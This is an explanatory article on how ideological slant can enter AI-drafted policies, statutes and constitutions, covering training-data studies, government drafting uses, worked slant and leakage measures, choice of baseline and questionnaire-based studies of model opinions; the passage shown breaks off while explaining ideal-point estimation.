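# Measuring ideological slant in AI-drafted policies, statutes and constitutions

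## How language models come to draft rules, and where their values could enter

Legislators, their staff and government agencies now use language models to draft rules. A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Someone who wants a bill types a request, often only a sentence or two, and gets back pages of text in legal form. The *principal* is the person, party or body the draft is for. The *brief* is the instructions together with everything they leave open, and a one-sentence request leaves most of the bill open. The model fills these gaps according to habits and preferences it acquired in training. If what it adds consistently favours one set of values or interests, the draft has a slant, possibly one that nobody asked for.

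### Two stages of training

Developers make a model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the program processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its internal numbers to better predict the next word. The result, a base model, can continue almost any text in the style of its sources but makes a poor assistant. The second stage, post-training or tuning, uses judgements about which answers are good. Developers give the model sample answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), give it pairs of answers with the better one marked (preference optimisation), or have it produce several answers and reward the ones that score well (reinforcement learning). Political views could enter at either stage without anyone intending it, because people with opinions wrote the text and made many of the judgements.

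In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) estimated how politically lopsided training data is. They took between about 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six training datasets for three families of openly documented models, and had two language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Nearly all were neutral. In the largest pre-training set, 3.84% of documents leaned left and 2.17% leaned right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six sets, by a factor of between 1.66 and about 6.3, with the largest imbalance in the set used for supervised fine-tuning. On a test set of news articles, this method correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning pieces but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true gap may be wider.

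The same researchers then gave the models 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each thousands of times in varied wording, and compared the models' stances on eight policy issues with the stances in the training documents. The correlation was 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match), and most base models showed the pattern before any tuning. A correlation over eight issues cannot establish that the documents caused the stances, but these results make it hard to attribute a model's politics to tuning alone.

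Pretraining also influences tuning. In many pipelines the judgements come from a reward model, a second program that scores answers, which developers usually build from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in the values that reward models favour to their base models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on different bases while controlling the source and quantity of the data.

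To establish cause and effect, researchers have to set the proportions of answers in the tuning data themselves, as *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does. The researchers took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats give one answer and most Republicans another, and did the same for groups divided by education and by religion. They then built tuning sets in which one group's answer made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10 points, and tuned three base models on them. Their agreement score is the number of questions on which the tuned model gives the first group's answer, divided by the number on which it gives either group's answer. In an invented example, 70% of the tuning examples carry the Democratic answer, and the tuned model gives the Democratic answer to 90 questions and the Republican answer to 10. The agreement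 score is 90/100 = 0.90, so the model has amplified the imbalance by 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.

All five sequences of tuning methods amplified the imbalance in this way on questions whose substance the tuning had covered. The amplification largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, though their preference still followed the mixture. On questions the tuning had not covered, the models moved in the same direction, but less strongly. The result on uncovered questions matters more for drafting, since few developers will have tuned a model on who should bear the burden of proof before a housing board.

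Once acquired, a preference could be hard to remove. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced set removed it, but preference optimisation on a balanced set changed it little. Liu and colleagues also found that preferences passed from a tuned model to smaller models trained on its output, even where that output contained no explicit opinion questions. These results come from fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions. They show how a consistent preference can arise and spread, but not whether it affects the clauses of a bill drafted by a model.

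### Models in lawmaking

In January 2023 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced what his office called the first federal legislation written by AI. His office's *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) includes both the prompt and the resulting resolution. In the prompt, ChatGPT was told that it was Lieu and asked for a comprehensive resolution "generally expressing support for Congress to focus on AI". The resolution supports that focus as a way to ensure that AI is safe and ethical, respects rights and privacy, and has widely distributed benefits. None of these goals was in the prompt. A resolution about outpacing foreign rivals or keeping regulation light would also have satisfied it.

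Lieu evidently accepted the additions, since TIME reports that the text needed no editing. So the model may simply have predicted what he wanted, helped by his name in the prompt. One draft for one congressman isn't enough to tell whether it did that or would make similar additions for anyone, and the resolution was nonbinding.

Later uses come closer to binding rules. In July 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered an AI review of the state's regulations. According to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025), the tool scans regulations and guidance documents and flags conflicts with statutes, redundancies and language that agencies could streamline. It reviews existing rules and does not write statutes. In Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia's AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025), Tanner Jones, co-founder of Vulcan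 Technologies, the company behind the tool, gives the example of a statute that sets a fine of $200 while the agency charges $300 under a rule since repealed. Jones has told Reason that the "tool is neutral", which is plausible when it compares two fines. Deciding which requirements are redundant takes more judgement. Because the order's declared aim is to reduce regulation, a tilt towards fewer rules would reflect the governor's aim and would not prove a preference in the model.

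The US Department of Transportation has gone further. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the department planned to write federal regulations with Google's Gemini. An attendee at a demonstration in December 2025 recalled the presenter estimating that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel told colleagues, "We want good enough." One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time. In the demonstration, Gemini produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, but apparently without the text that would have gone into the Code of Federal Regulations. Without that text, the document would not change anyone's obligations, though its preamble would still give the model plenty of room for tone and argument.

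AI-drafted bills have reached the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers draft for members of the US House of Representatives. Owen Dahlkamp first reported this in Politico on August 17, 2026, after interviewing eight current and former officials who had worked in or with the office. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, relays from his article that one person who had advised the office said its lawyers spend longer fixing such bills than they would spend writing them from scratch, and that four congressional staffers called AI use increasingly routine. The same month, a Republican aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer about writing appropriations amendments with Microsoft's Copilot.

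The reported problems involve small drafting details. *AI-Generated Bills Are Reportedly Causing Problems In The Capitol* (Moon, 2026) mentions a definition of "state" that covers only the 50 states. *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (TaxProf Blog, 2026) quotes Wade Ballou, who headed the office from 2016 to 2024, on the choice between a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant. That choice looks technical but has large effects on who gains. A $1,000 deduction saves $370 for a taxpayer whose top rate is 37% and $120 for one whose top rate is 12%. A $1,000 credit saves both of them $1,000, provided they owe that much. If a brief asks only for "tax relief" and a model writes "deduction", the draft settles who should get the relief, which the brief left open.

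How many bills begin this way is unknown, and the office's workload is a poor guide. In April 2025 its head reported that requests had risen 72% over the first 60 days of the new Congress, from 3,271 to 5,623 (Burke, 2025, *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*). He did not attribute the rise to AI, and the number of bills introduced had been climbing for years before chatbots existed. He also said the office had recently opened a "formatting only" track, on which clients can have their own text formatted without any legal review. A chatbot's choices could therefore end up in an introduced bill without a drafting lawyer weighing them.

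Elsewhere, most of the uses of AI that Stokel-Walker (2026) collects in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* are for tasks surrounding the drafting of law, such as writing explanatory notes in New Zealand, checking bills against drafting standards in Italy, and classifying legislative material in Brazil. McQue notes in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that no regulation in the United States limits the use of AI to write laws or requires a human to draft them.

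### Policy, statute, constitution

A drafter's preferences matter more in some kinds of document than in others. A policy states what an organisation intends to do and roughly how. It can leave most of the detail to the people who carry it out, and the body that adopted it can usually change it by deciding to.

A statute is law, so it has to be definite enough for officials to apply and courts to enforce. It is also harder to undo than a policy. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) explains that both houses of Congress must pass a federal bill, and then the president must sign it or let it become law unsigned, or two-thirds of each house must override a veto. Repeal follows the same process. Regulations, such as those the Transportation Department writes, sit between policy and statute because an agency makes them under powers granted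 by a statute.

A constitution sets out who may make other rules, by what procedures and within what limits. It leaves nearly all the content of later laws open, often in broad phrases, for people to contest through those powers and procedures. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. A drafter's habit might therefore last for generations in a constitution, whereas a city could correct it in a policy the next month. Models have drafted constitutions in research settings. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had them write one for an imagined community of AI agents.

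Open wording leaves choices to the people who later interpret it. Killion (2021) points out in *Understanding Federal Legislation* that legislators in committee or on the floor, or officials in an agency, may interpret a provision differently from the congressional drafter.

### What a brief leaves to the drafter

Human drafters have long known that a client's instructions leave many choices open. According to TaxProf Blog, Ward Hussey, the principal tax drafter in the House for much of the postwar period, would grill congressional staff on policy choices, consequences and alternatives before writing a line of statute. Section 281a of title 2 of the US Code, published by GovInfo, requires House drafters' office to "maintain impartiality as to issues of legislative policy", so a lawyer there who finds a gap in the instructions has good reason to ask the client to decide. When a model turns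 one sentence into a finished bill, that conversation doesn't happen, although a staffer could restore much of it by telling the model to ask questions first.

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel says a draft has to settle who the policy applies to, who administers it, what happens if people do not follow it, when it takes effect, and how it fits with existing law. If a draft leaves something out, a background rule fills the gap, whether or not the drafter had that rule in mind. A federal bill with no effective date takes effect on the day of enactment, and one that requires government action without mentioning money implicitly authorises Congress to appropriate an unlimited sum for it.

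An invented example, the Permits Act, will serve from here on. A city council wants a law on permission to build housing, and its brief reads: "Draft a Permits Act. A board of seven members decides applications to build housing in the city. It should decide each application within 90 days, after hearing the people affected, and there should be a right of appeal." This is a fuller brief than Lieu's. It still leaves at least six things open:

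| Left open by the brief | One possible provision | Another possible provision |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the board misses the 90-day deadline | The application counts as approved | The application counts as refused |
| Who may appeal | The applicant only | Any resident of the city |
| Who must prove what | Objectors must show that the building would do harm | The applicant must show that it would not |
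| Who appoints the board | The mayor | The city's neighbourhood associations |
| How many votes an approval needs | Four of seven | Five of seven |
| When the Act expires | Never | After five years, unless the council renews it |

With only two options each, the six choices allow 64 different Acts that all fit the brief. A real drafter would face more choices. California Globe's list of questions for people drafting licensing statutes also includes exemptions, fees, minimum qualifications, grounds for revoking a licence, and whether the new rules apply to people already in business.

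The Permits Act divides people who want to build from people who live next door, and the choices in the table shift power between them. This division only partly matches the one between left and right. A property developer and a campaigner for cheap rental housing may both want quick approvals, while a homeowner worried about property values and an environmentalist worried about trees may both object to the same project.

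## What counts as slant, and measured against what

For measurement, slant means a systematic difference between a draft and a declared baseline, in a direction that favours one set of values or interests. The *baseline* is the position the draft is compared with, such as the principal's wishes, existing law or public opinion. Anyone measuring slant has to choose how to score drafts and which baseline to compare them with.

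### Slant and leakage as numbers

One crude way to score a draft of the Permits Act is to count how many of the six open choices it settles in favour of people who want to build. Five of the choices have an option that favours them: approval when the board misses its deadline, appeals by the applicant only, objectors having to prove harm, a board appointed by the mayor, and approval by four votes. The sixth, the expiry date, is not counted because who gains from it depends on what rules would apply once the Act lapsed. Scores therefore run from 0 to 5.

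Let a model *m* draft the Act several times from the same brief *b* for the same principal *p*. Score each draft and call the average A(*m*, *b*, *p*). If B is the baseline's score, then

slant = A(*m*, *b*, *p*) − B.

Suppose ten drafts score 4, 3, 4, 5, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 4, for an average of 4.0, and a survey puts the city's median resident at 2. The slant is 4.0 − 2 = +2.0, which means that the drafts have, on average, two more clauses that favor builders than the median resident wanted.

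*Leakage* is the part of this difference that comes from the model and not from the client or the brief. To estimate it, a researcher needs other drafters. Suppose a group of drafting lawyers receive the same brief from the same council, and their drafts average R = 3.4. The slant then splits in two:

A − B = (A − R) + (R − B), or 2.0 = 0.6 + 1.4.

The estimated leakage is 0.6. The other 1.4 would also have appeared if the lawyers had written the draft, perhaps because they would have inferred from a 90-day limit in the brief that the council wants speed. B does not appear in A − R, so the estimate of leakage is the same whatever the baseline.

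The estimate depends on the comparison with lawyers, who have habits of their own, so the 0.6 mixes the model's habits with theirs. A gap would also appear if the model guessed the council's wishes better than the lawyers did, even if its own values played no part. Ted Lieu's resolution raised the same doubt. Giving the model the same brief for clients with opposed interests helps distinguish good guesses from habits, because a habit persists when the client changes.

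### Chance, mistakes and loyal service

Drafts vary from run to run. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that a model could be neutral on average and still biased in a particular instance. The ten invented scores have a standard deviation, roughly their typical distance from the average, of 0.67. Dividing by the square root of ten gives a standard error of 0.21 for the average, so chance alone is very unlikely to produce a slant of 2.0. The leakage of 0.6 is less certain. If ten lawyers' drafts vary as much as the model's, the standard error of the difference is about 0.30, and chance alone would produce a gap of 0.6 or more around 6% of the time. More drafts would settle whether the leakage is real, but they would not help a council that asked for one draft and adopted it, because the council is affected by the slant of that draft,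 not the average.

Mistakes are hard to separate from slant. A definition of "state" that covers only the 50 states is bad drafting, but it also leaves out the District of Columbia and the territories. A model that made this mistake once would have done so by accident, but if it made the mistake in every bill, the same people would lose each time. The omission would then count as slant even if incompetence caused it, because slant is defined by direction and regularity, not motive.

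A partisan draft may only show that the model did what its client asked. Suppose a builders' association asks for a Permits Act that helps its members as much as possible, and the model writes one that scores 5. The slant is zero measured against the association's wishes and +3 measured against the median resident. If lawyers would also have written a 5, there is no leakage. There would be leakage if the neighbourhood associations made an equally partisan request and the model wrote them a 2 where lawyers would have written a 0.

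### Choosing a baseline

There is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it, as *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) acknowledges. The standards below all have defenders, and they give different results for the same text.

The client's wishes are the natural starting point, because a drafter works for somebody. Fisher and colleagues use the term "reflective neutrality" for chatbots that mirror the user's own leaning, which gives users control but may reinforce their existing bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) partly follows this idea, counting one-sided answers as biased only where several legitimate views exist and the user has not asked for one side. In drafting, though, clients often have no wish about a clause until someone shows it to them. A council that has never thought about the burden of proof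 may accept whatever the draft contains, so its acceptance is weak evidence of what it would have chosen. A researcher can instead ask the council about each choice before the model writes anything. But a law also binds people who were never the drafter's clients, and even a perfect match with the council's wishes does not account for theirs.

Measuring slant against the median citizen, the person in the middle when everyone lines up by opinion, takes those people into account. Democratic law ought to bear some relation to what the public wants, and surveys can estimate that. But many people may have no opinion for a survey to record on a subject like appeal rights, and a majority may want something unfair to a minority. The result also depends on how the median is calculated. Suppose three residents each want the builders' option on two of three clauses: the first on clauses one and two,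 the second on one and three, and the third on two and three. Two of the three residents support the builders' option on each clause, so a clause-by-clause poll yields an Act with three builder-friendly clauses, although every resident wanted two. A researcher who takes the median of each clause and one who takes the median of the totals will therefore report slants that differ by one clause.

Existing human law has the advantage as a baseline that it is already written in clauses and came out of real bargaining between interests. It suits a brief that asks for a tidier version of current rules, but not one that asks for reform, because a council that asks for faster permits wants to change the current law. It also preserves whatever advantages earlier winners wrote into it. Similarly, Fisher and colleagues point out that inaction implicitly favours the side that is already stronger.

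Researchers can measure slant without locating a political centre by checking whether a model treats opposing sides equally. Anthropic, for instance, compares a model's answers to paired requests from opposing perspectives. Equal treatment can mean giving every side the same draft, or giving every side a draft equally close to what it asked for. The second standard, equal service, is more useful for drafting, because a model that gives the same builder-friendly Act to the builders and the neighbours serves the neighbours badly. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with what they call uniform neutrality, where a system's responses stay consistent across users but may each still be biased. Equal service still requires someone to decide which sides to pair, and on housing the developer and the campaigner for cheap rentals may belong on the same side.

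Under the equal-approval standard, a draft passes if people who disagree with each other approve of it at similar rates. No expert has to decide which clauses help whom. The weakness is that readers base their approval on what they notice, and they notice a warm preamble more than a voting threshold. A draft that both sides dislike equally would also pass.

In the invented city, the model from the first example might fare as follows.

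| Baseline | What the researcher finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The council's wishes | Asked in advance, the council chooses the builders' side on 4 clauses | No slant |
| The median resident | A survey gives a score of 2 | +2.0 towards builders |
| Existing law | The city's current permit rules score 1 | +3.0 towards builders |
| Equal treatment | Builders want a 5 and get a 5; neighbours want a 0 and get a 2 | Neighbours get worse service, by 2 clauses |
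| Equal approval | 60% of residents who want more building approve, against 35% of those who want less | A gap of 25 points |

The council and a neighbour could truthfully disagree about the draft, with the council saying it has no slant and the neighbour saying it has a large one, because they use different baselines. The leakage is 0.6 in either case. Measured against the council's wishes, the slant is 0 = 0.6 − 0.6, because the lawyers would have given the council less than it wanted and the model's tilt happened to make up the difference. Since the baseline can change the result this much, a researcher should declare it before scoring anything. Otherwise, the result may influence which baseline the researcher chooses.

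### Neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect

Political philosophers have long argued over whether a state can or should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. They are thinking of religions and ways of living more than of political parties, but one of their distinctions is useful for assessing drafts. *Neutrality of aim* requires that the state do nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine", in John Rawls's 1993 formulation, quoted by Fisher and colleagues. A comprehensive doctrine is a person's overall view of life and of right and wrong. *Neutrality of effect* requires that a rule's consequences favour no such view.

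Most defenders of neutrality do not ask for neutrality of effect. Rawls (1988), in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, gave it up as impracticable because any just constitution will influence which ways of life attract followers. Will Kymlicka, in *Liberal Individualism and Liberal Neutrality* (1989), argued that liberals should ask for neutral justifications rather than neutral consequences, since free speech and free association predictably let some ways of life flourish at the expense of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* confirms that defenders generally mention neutrality of effect to set it aside, and cites Wall (2001), who argues that they do so too quickly.

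Joseph Raz, a critic of state neutrality, also distinguished in 1986 between a state that takes no sides and one that keeps ideals out of its justifications. The Permits Act can meet one of these standards without meeting the other. A preamble praising traditional neighbourhoods brings in an ideal even if no clause acts on it, while a four-vote threshold helps builders without mentioning any ideal.

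A clause with a neutral aim can also have a lopsided effect. The clause that treats an application as approved when the board misses its deadline might be meant to get applicants an answer on time, which many neighbours would accept as reasonable. But if the board receives 200 applications a year and decides 150 of them in time, the clause approves 50 buildings that the board never ruled on. The opposite default would block the same 50. If the board always met its deadline, neither clause would directly decide any case. Readers therefore can't work out the size of the effect from the text alone.

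It is unclear whether a model's draft has an aim in the relevant sense. Rabanos and Spaić (2026) argue in *The Death of the Legal Author* that language models generate legal text without intention, and that such text can still be law. They describe an act that the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, adopted in 2023. A councillor, Ramiro Rosário, had generated the whole text with ChatGPT from a 49-word prompt and revealed this only afterwards. On their account, the aims behind such an act would have to be those of Rosário, the colleagues who voted for it, or the developer who trained the model. Others may think that training gives a model something close enough to aims. Slant and leakage don't depend on the answer, because both are calculated from scores given to the text.

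### If every rule favours someone

An old objection holds that slant cannot be measured because every rule favours someone, so no draft is neutral.

The premise is mostly right about effects. A few rules, such as which side of the road to drive on, favour hardly anyone once everybody follows them. But in the contested clauses of a Permits Act, each possible threshold for approval favours builders or neighbours more than the next one does, and omitting the threshold leaves the matter to a background rule that also favours someone. Fisher and colleagues add that a position halfway between left and right is itself political, and that neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that not everyone ranks first. The premise is less secure about reasons. They allow that neutrality of justification, which requires only that political principles not rest on the superiority of one idea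 of the good life, may be possible for people who accept the values behind it.

If "neutral" means favouring nobody, the second step follows, but the third does not. Measuring a difference requires a declared starting point, but not a neutral one. Surveyors measure hills from sea level by convention, and a different convention would change every height but not the difference between two hills. Drafts can also be compared without a perfect draft. OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity it wanted, and even these did not score zero on its bias scale, yet the scale still separated its newer models from its older ones.

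Leakage is the stronger reply because it compares drafters and so needs no neutral rule. When the baseline moves from the median resident to existing law, the invented model's slant rises from 2.0 to 3.0, but its leakage stays at 0.6. Someone certain that no neutral Permits Act could exist can still accept that the model's drafts favour builders more than the lawyers' drafts do.

The comparison does not show which drafter a city should prefer, since the lawyers may have the worse habit. It also misses any slant the drafters share. If most models have picked up the tilt that Ceron and colleagues found in training data, comparing models with each other will show little or no leakage. Human drafters are a better check, but they have shared habits too.

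The result also depends on how the score weights each issue. Suppose a model favours builders on the deadline and on appeals, while the lawyers favour them only on the burden of proof. With equal weights, the model scores 2 and the lawyers 1, so the model leans further towards builders. If the burden of proof counts three times as much as each of the others, the lawyers score 3, and the model leans towards the neighbours by comparison. No formula can settle the weights, but a researcher can report whether reasonable changes to them would change the result.

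Fisher and colleagues argue that AI cannot be fully politically neutral, both for theoretical reasons and because biased data and human judgements go into the models. Following Raz, they hold that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. For a single response, the options are to refuse, avoid the question, present all reasonable views, or add a label that discloses the response's bias. For a whole system, they are to treat all users alike, mirror each user, or disclose the system's general leanings. The eighth is to have a market of many systems with different biases, so that people can compare them or choose between them.

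They also tested which of these approaches models used when answering questions. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without disclosing it about 21% of the time. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and human checkers agreed with its labels in 75% of a small sample.

The list fits answers better than statutes. An answer can lay out both sides of a housing dispute, but an Act has to specify whether the board's silence counts as approval or rejection. If the model refuses to draft, the council has no bill, and if it avoids the question, the bill is incomplete. Disclosure still works for statutes. A model could attach a note listing the choices it made and the alternatives, or supply two versions of each disputed clause, so that the council knows what it is choosing.

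### The US federal neutrality requirement

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. It directs US agency heads to buy only language models developed in accordance with two principles. Under the first, truth-seeking, models must answer factual requests truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, ideological neutrality, they must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas"; the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find them.

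This implies that slant is measured mainly against the user's request. An agency lawyer may ask for a rule that puts every burden on builders, and the resulting tilt does not breach the requirements. The word "intentionally" limits the developer's duty to deliberate slant, so a tilt that a model absorbed unintentionally from its training data falls outside that sentence, though the demand for neutral tools just before it might cover such a tilt. Vendors can also meet the requirement to be transparent about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. But the request is not the only standard. Truth-seeking applies whatever the user wants, and the choice of example sets a neutral point that people who see diversity programmes as part of equal treatment would put elsewhere.

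In December 2025, the director of the Office of Management and Budget followed the order with guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). New contracts must include terms on both principles, and vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, resources for users and a way for them to report violations. Agencies may ask for more, including the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. The baseline for a paired test is equal treatment, while the order's baseline is mainly the user's request. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance lapses after two years unless the director extends it. It covers any language model an agency procures, for any use, except in national security systems. A model that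 the Transportation Department bought to write regulations would be covered, but one that a congressional aide uses to draft a bill would not, because the order binds executive agencies and not Congress.

The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, then spent most of 2026 working on a standard contract clause. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations objected to the June draft. They argued that it did not explain how to measure ideas such as "objectivity" and that it let the government judge compliance by its own benchmarks, which an administration could use to pressure developers to serve its politics. The final clause, dated September 28, replaced the two principles with a single duty to make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*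 (2026). It took effect on October 19.

FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. "Unsolicited" again makes the user's request the baseline, this time regardless of the developer's intent, which brings the test close to leakage. The test would be easy to apply to a paragraph of political opinion in a summary of road statistics, but it is harder to apply to drafted rules. The council's brief for the Permits Act does not mention the burden of proof, but the board cannot decide a disputed case without a rule on it. The council's request therefore calls for some rule on the burden, but not for the particular one the model chooses.

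## Stated opinion: questionnaires, votes and budgets

The easiest way to look for a drafter's values is to ask for its opinions. An *orientation test* is a fixed questionnaire that places the respondent on one or more political axes. Researchers began giving such tests to ChatGPT soon after its release in late 2022, and most results since then have put chat models left of centre. Later studies had models vote on bills or divide up a budget. None of the studies in this section had a model write a rule, so their results are relevant to drafting only if a model's opinions affect its drafts.

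### How a questionnaire becomes a score

The Political Compass, a website that many of these studies use, presents 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The site turns the answers into two coordinates between −10 and +10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Researchers usually test a model by sending each proposition as a separate request, with the four options and an instruction to pick one.

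The site does not publish its formula, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it in *Navigating the digital spectrum* by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting weights to the resulting scores. They found that 18 propositions affect only the economic coordinate, 43 affect only the social one, and one affects neither. Moving from one extreme option to the other shifts the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average and the social coordinate by 0.47.

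In an invented example, the proposition "Taxes on business are too high" has four options worth −0.55, −0.20, +0.20 and +0.55 on the economic axis. A model gives them probabilities of 50%, 30%, 20% and 0%, so its expected score is 0.5 × (−0.55) + 0.3 × (−0.20) + 0.2 × 0.20 = −0.295. If it had the same expected score on all 18 economic propositions, its total would be about −5.3. The website chose where to put zero on this scale, and Debevc and colleagues point out that there is no reason to think it marks the average opinion of any public.

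Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used public opinion as the baseline instead. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys, with the answers of the US population and of 60 groups within it. For each question, they took the probabilities a model gave the options and calculated how far these would have to move along the scale to match the human answers. If 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people choose options one to four, and a model gives those options probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the model's answers are on average one step further along the scale. The maximum distance is three steps, so the model's score is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67.

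On most topics, the answers of the nine models tested matched those of the US public about as closely as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change match each other. Tuning on human feedback moved models' answers towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Models trained only on internet text gave answers closer to the views of less educated, lower-income or conservative people, according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023).

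A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model shares a group's opinions, though. In the example above, a model that gave every answer equal probability would score 0.83. OpenAI's small pretrained model ada scored 0.81 with very conservative Americans and 0.79 with very liberal ones, while the heavily tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.66 and 0.71. The tuned model had moved towards liberals relative to conservatives, but it matched both groups worse, partly because it put nearly all its probability on single answers, such as more than 99% on approval of Joe Biden.

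### Why the number moves

For *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to each of 24 chat models, ten times per test, in the winter of 2023–24. Each request included randomly chosen neutral phrases before and after the question. A second model matched the reply to one of the allowed answers, and if the first model refused to answer, the program tried again up to ten times. On the Political Compass, the models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis (left) and −4.19 on the social axis (libertarian). Nearly all the other tests gave similar results, but the Nolan Test classified most of the same models as centrists.

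Five base models scored near the centre, but Rozado called the result inconclusive. About 42% of their replies were unusable, and the automatic matching agreed with his own reading of a sample only 56% of the time, compared with 93% for the chat models. His follow-up, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), again placed base models near the centre on orientation tests, but three other methods placed them slightly to the left.

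Researchers had been forcing models to pick an option and then reporting which side they chose. Without that instruction, models often don't choose. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the Political Compass without requiring a choice. Three versions of GPT and one open model never chose an option, and even the most compliant model failed to choose about a quarter of the time. In a sample of the replies that chose no option, 63% argued both sides.

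Röttger and colleagues then kept the forced choice but changed the wording of the question. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceives" the propositions and (−3.2, −4.4) when asked to "state" its opinion, a larger gap than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same website's 2020 chart. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions. But its overall position always stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass, as did that of the other model they tested this way.

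In a third experiment, which came closer to writing, the researchers asked the same two models for blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance on each proposition. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral 7B, the model mostly agreed when picking an option but mostly disagreed in its own prose. No proposition moved from disagreement to agreement. About two-thirds of the changes on economic questions were from left to right. This evidence covers short persuasive texts, but even there the questionnaire results were wrong about the model's position on roughly a third of the issues.

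Debevc and colleagues' study shows how much a score depends on how the test is given. They tested eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of language, wording, option order and other features for each model and setting. Changing the language often moved a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Option order can distort scores much more. A program that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores (0.0, +4.36), which would appear strongly authoritarian. The researchers therefore also reversed the options and their labels and averaged the results to cancel out the effect of choosing by position.

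After this correction, the larger models still leaned left and libertarian, while the smallest stayed near the centre. Gemma 3 27B gave left-leaning answers to 71% of the economic propositions, while the smallest Gemma did so for 50%, the rate expected from random answers. A score near zero can therefore mean either that a model is moderate or that its answers hardly depend on the questions.

### Placing models among legislators

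Political scientists mostly judge politicians by their votes. They estimate each voter's *ideal point*, a position on an ideological scale, from a pattern of yes-or-no choices. In an invented example, four council members vote on three proposals to ease building rules.

| | Garden flats | Four-storey blocks | Towers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cho | Yes | Yes | No |
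| Dev | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The method assumes that each member has a position on a line and prefers the proposal or the status quo, whichever is nearer. The proposal's cutting point is halfway between the two, with the Yes votes on one side and the No votes on the other. Here the order Ana, Ben, Cho, Dev explains every vote, and the three cutting points fall between neighbours. If positions vary along two dimensions, each cutting point becomes a *cutting line* across a map.

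The software estimates both the positions and the lines from the votes. It starts with a guess, adjusts the lines to fit the votes, adjusts the positions to fit the lines, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Because voters are not perfectly consistent, it works with probabilities. In one simple version, a voter at position x votes Yes on a proposal with cutting point c with probability 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − c))), where k measures how sharply the proposal divides people. With k = 2, the chance of a Yes vote is 50% for a voter at the cutting point and 88% for a voter one unit above it.

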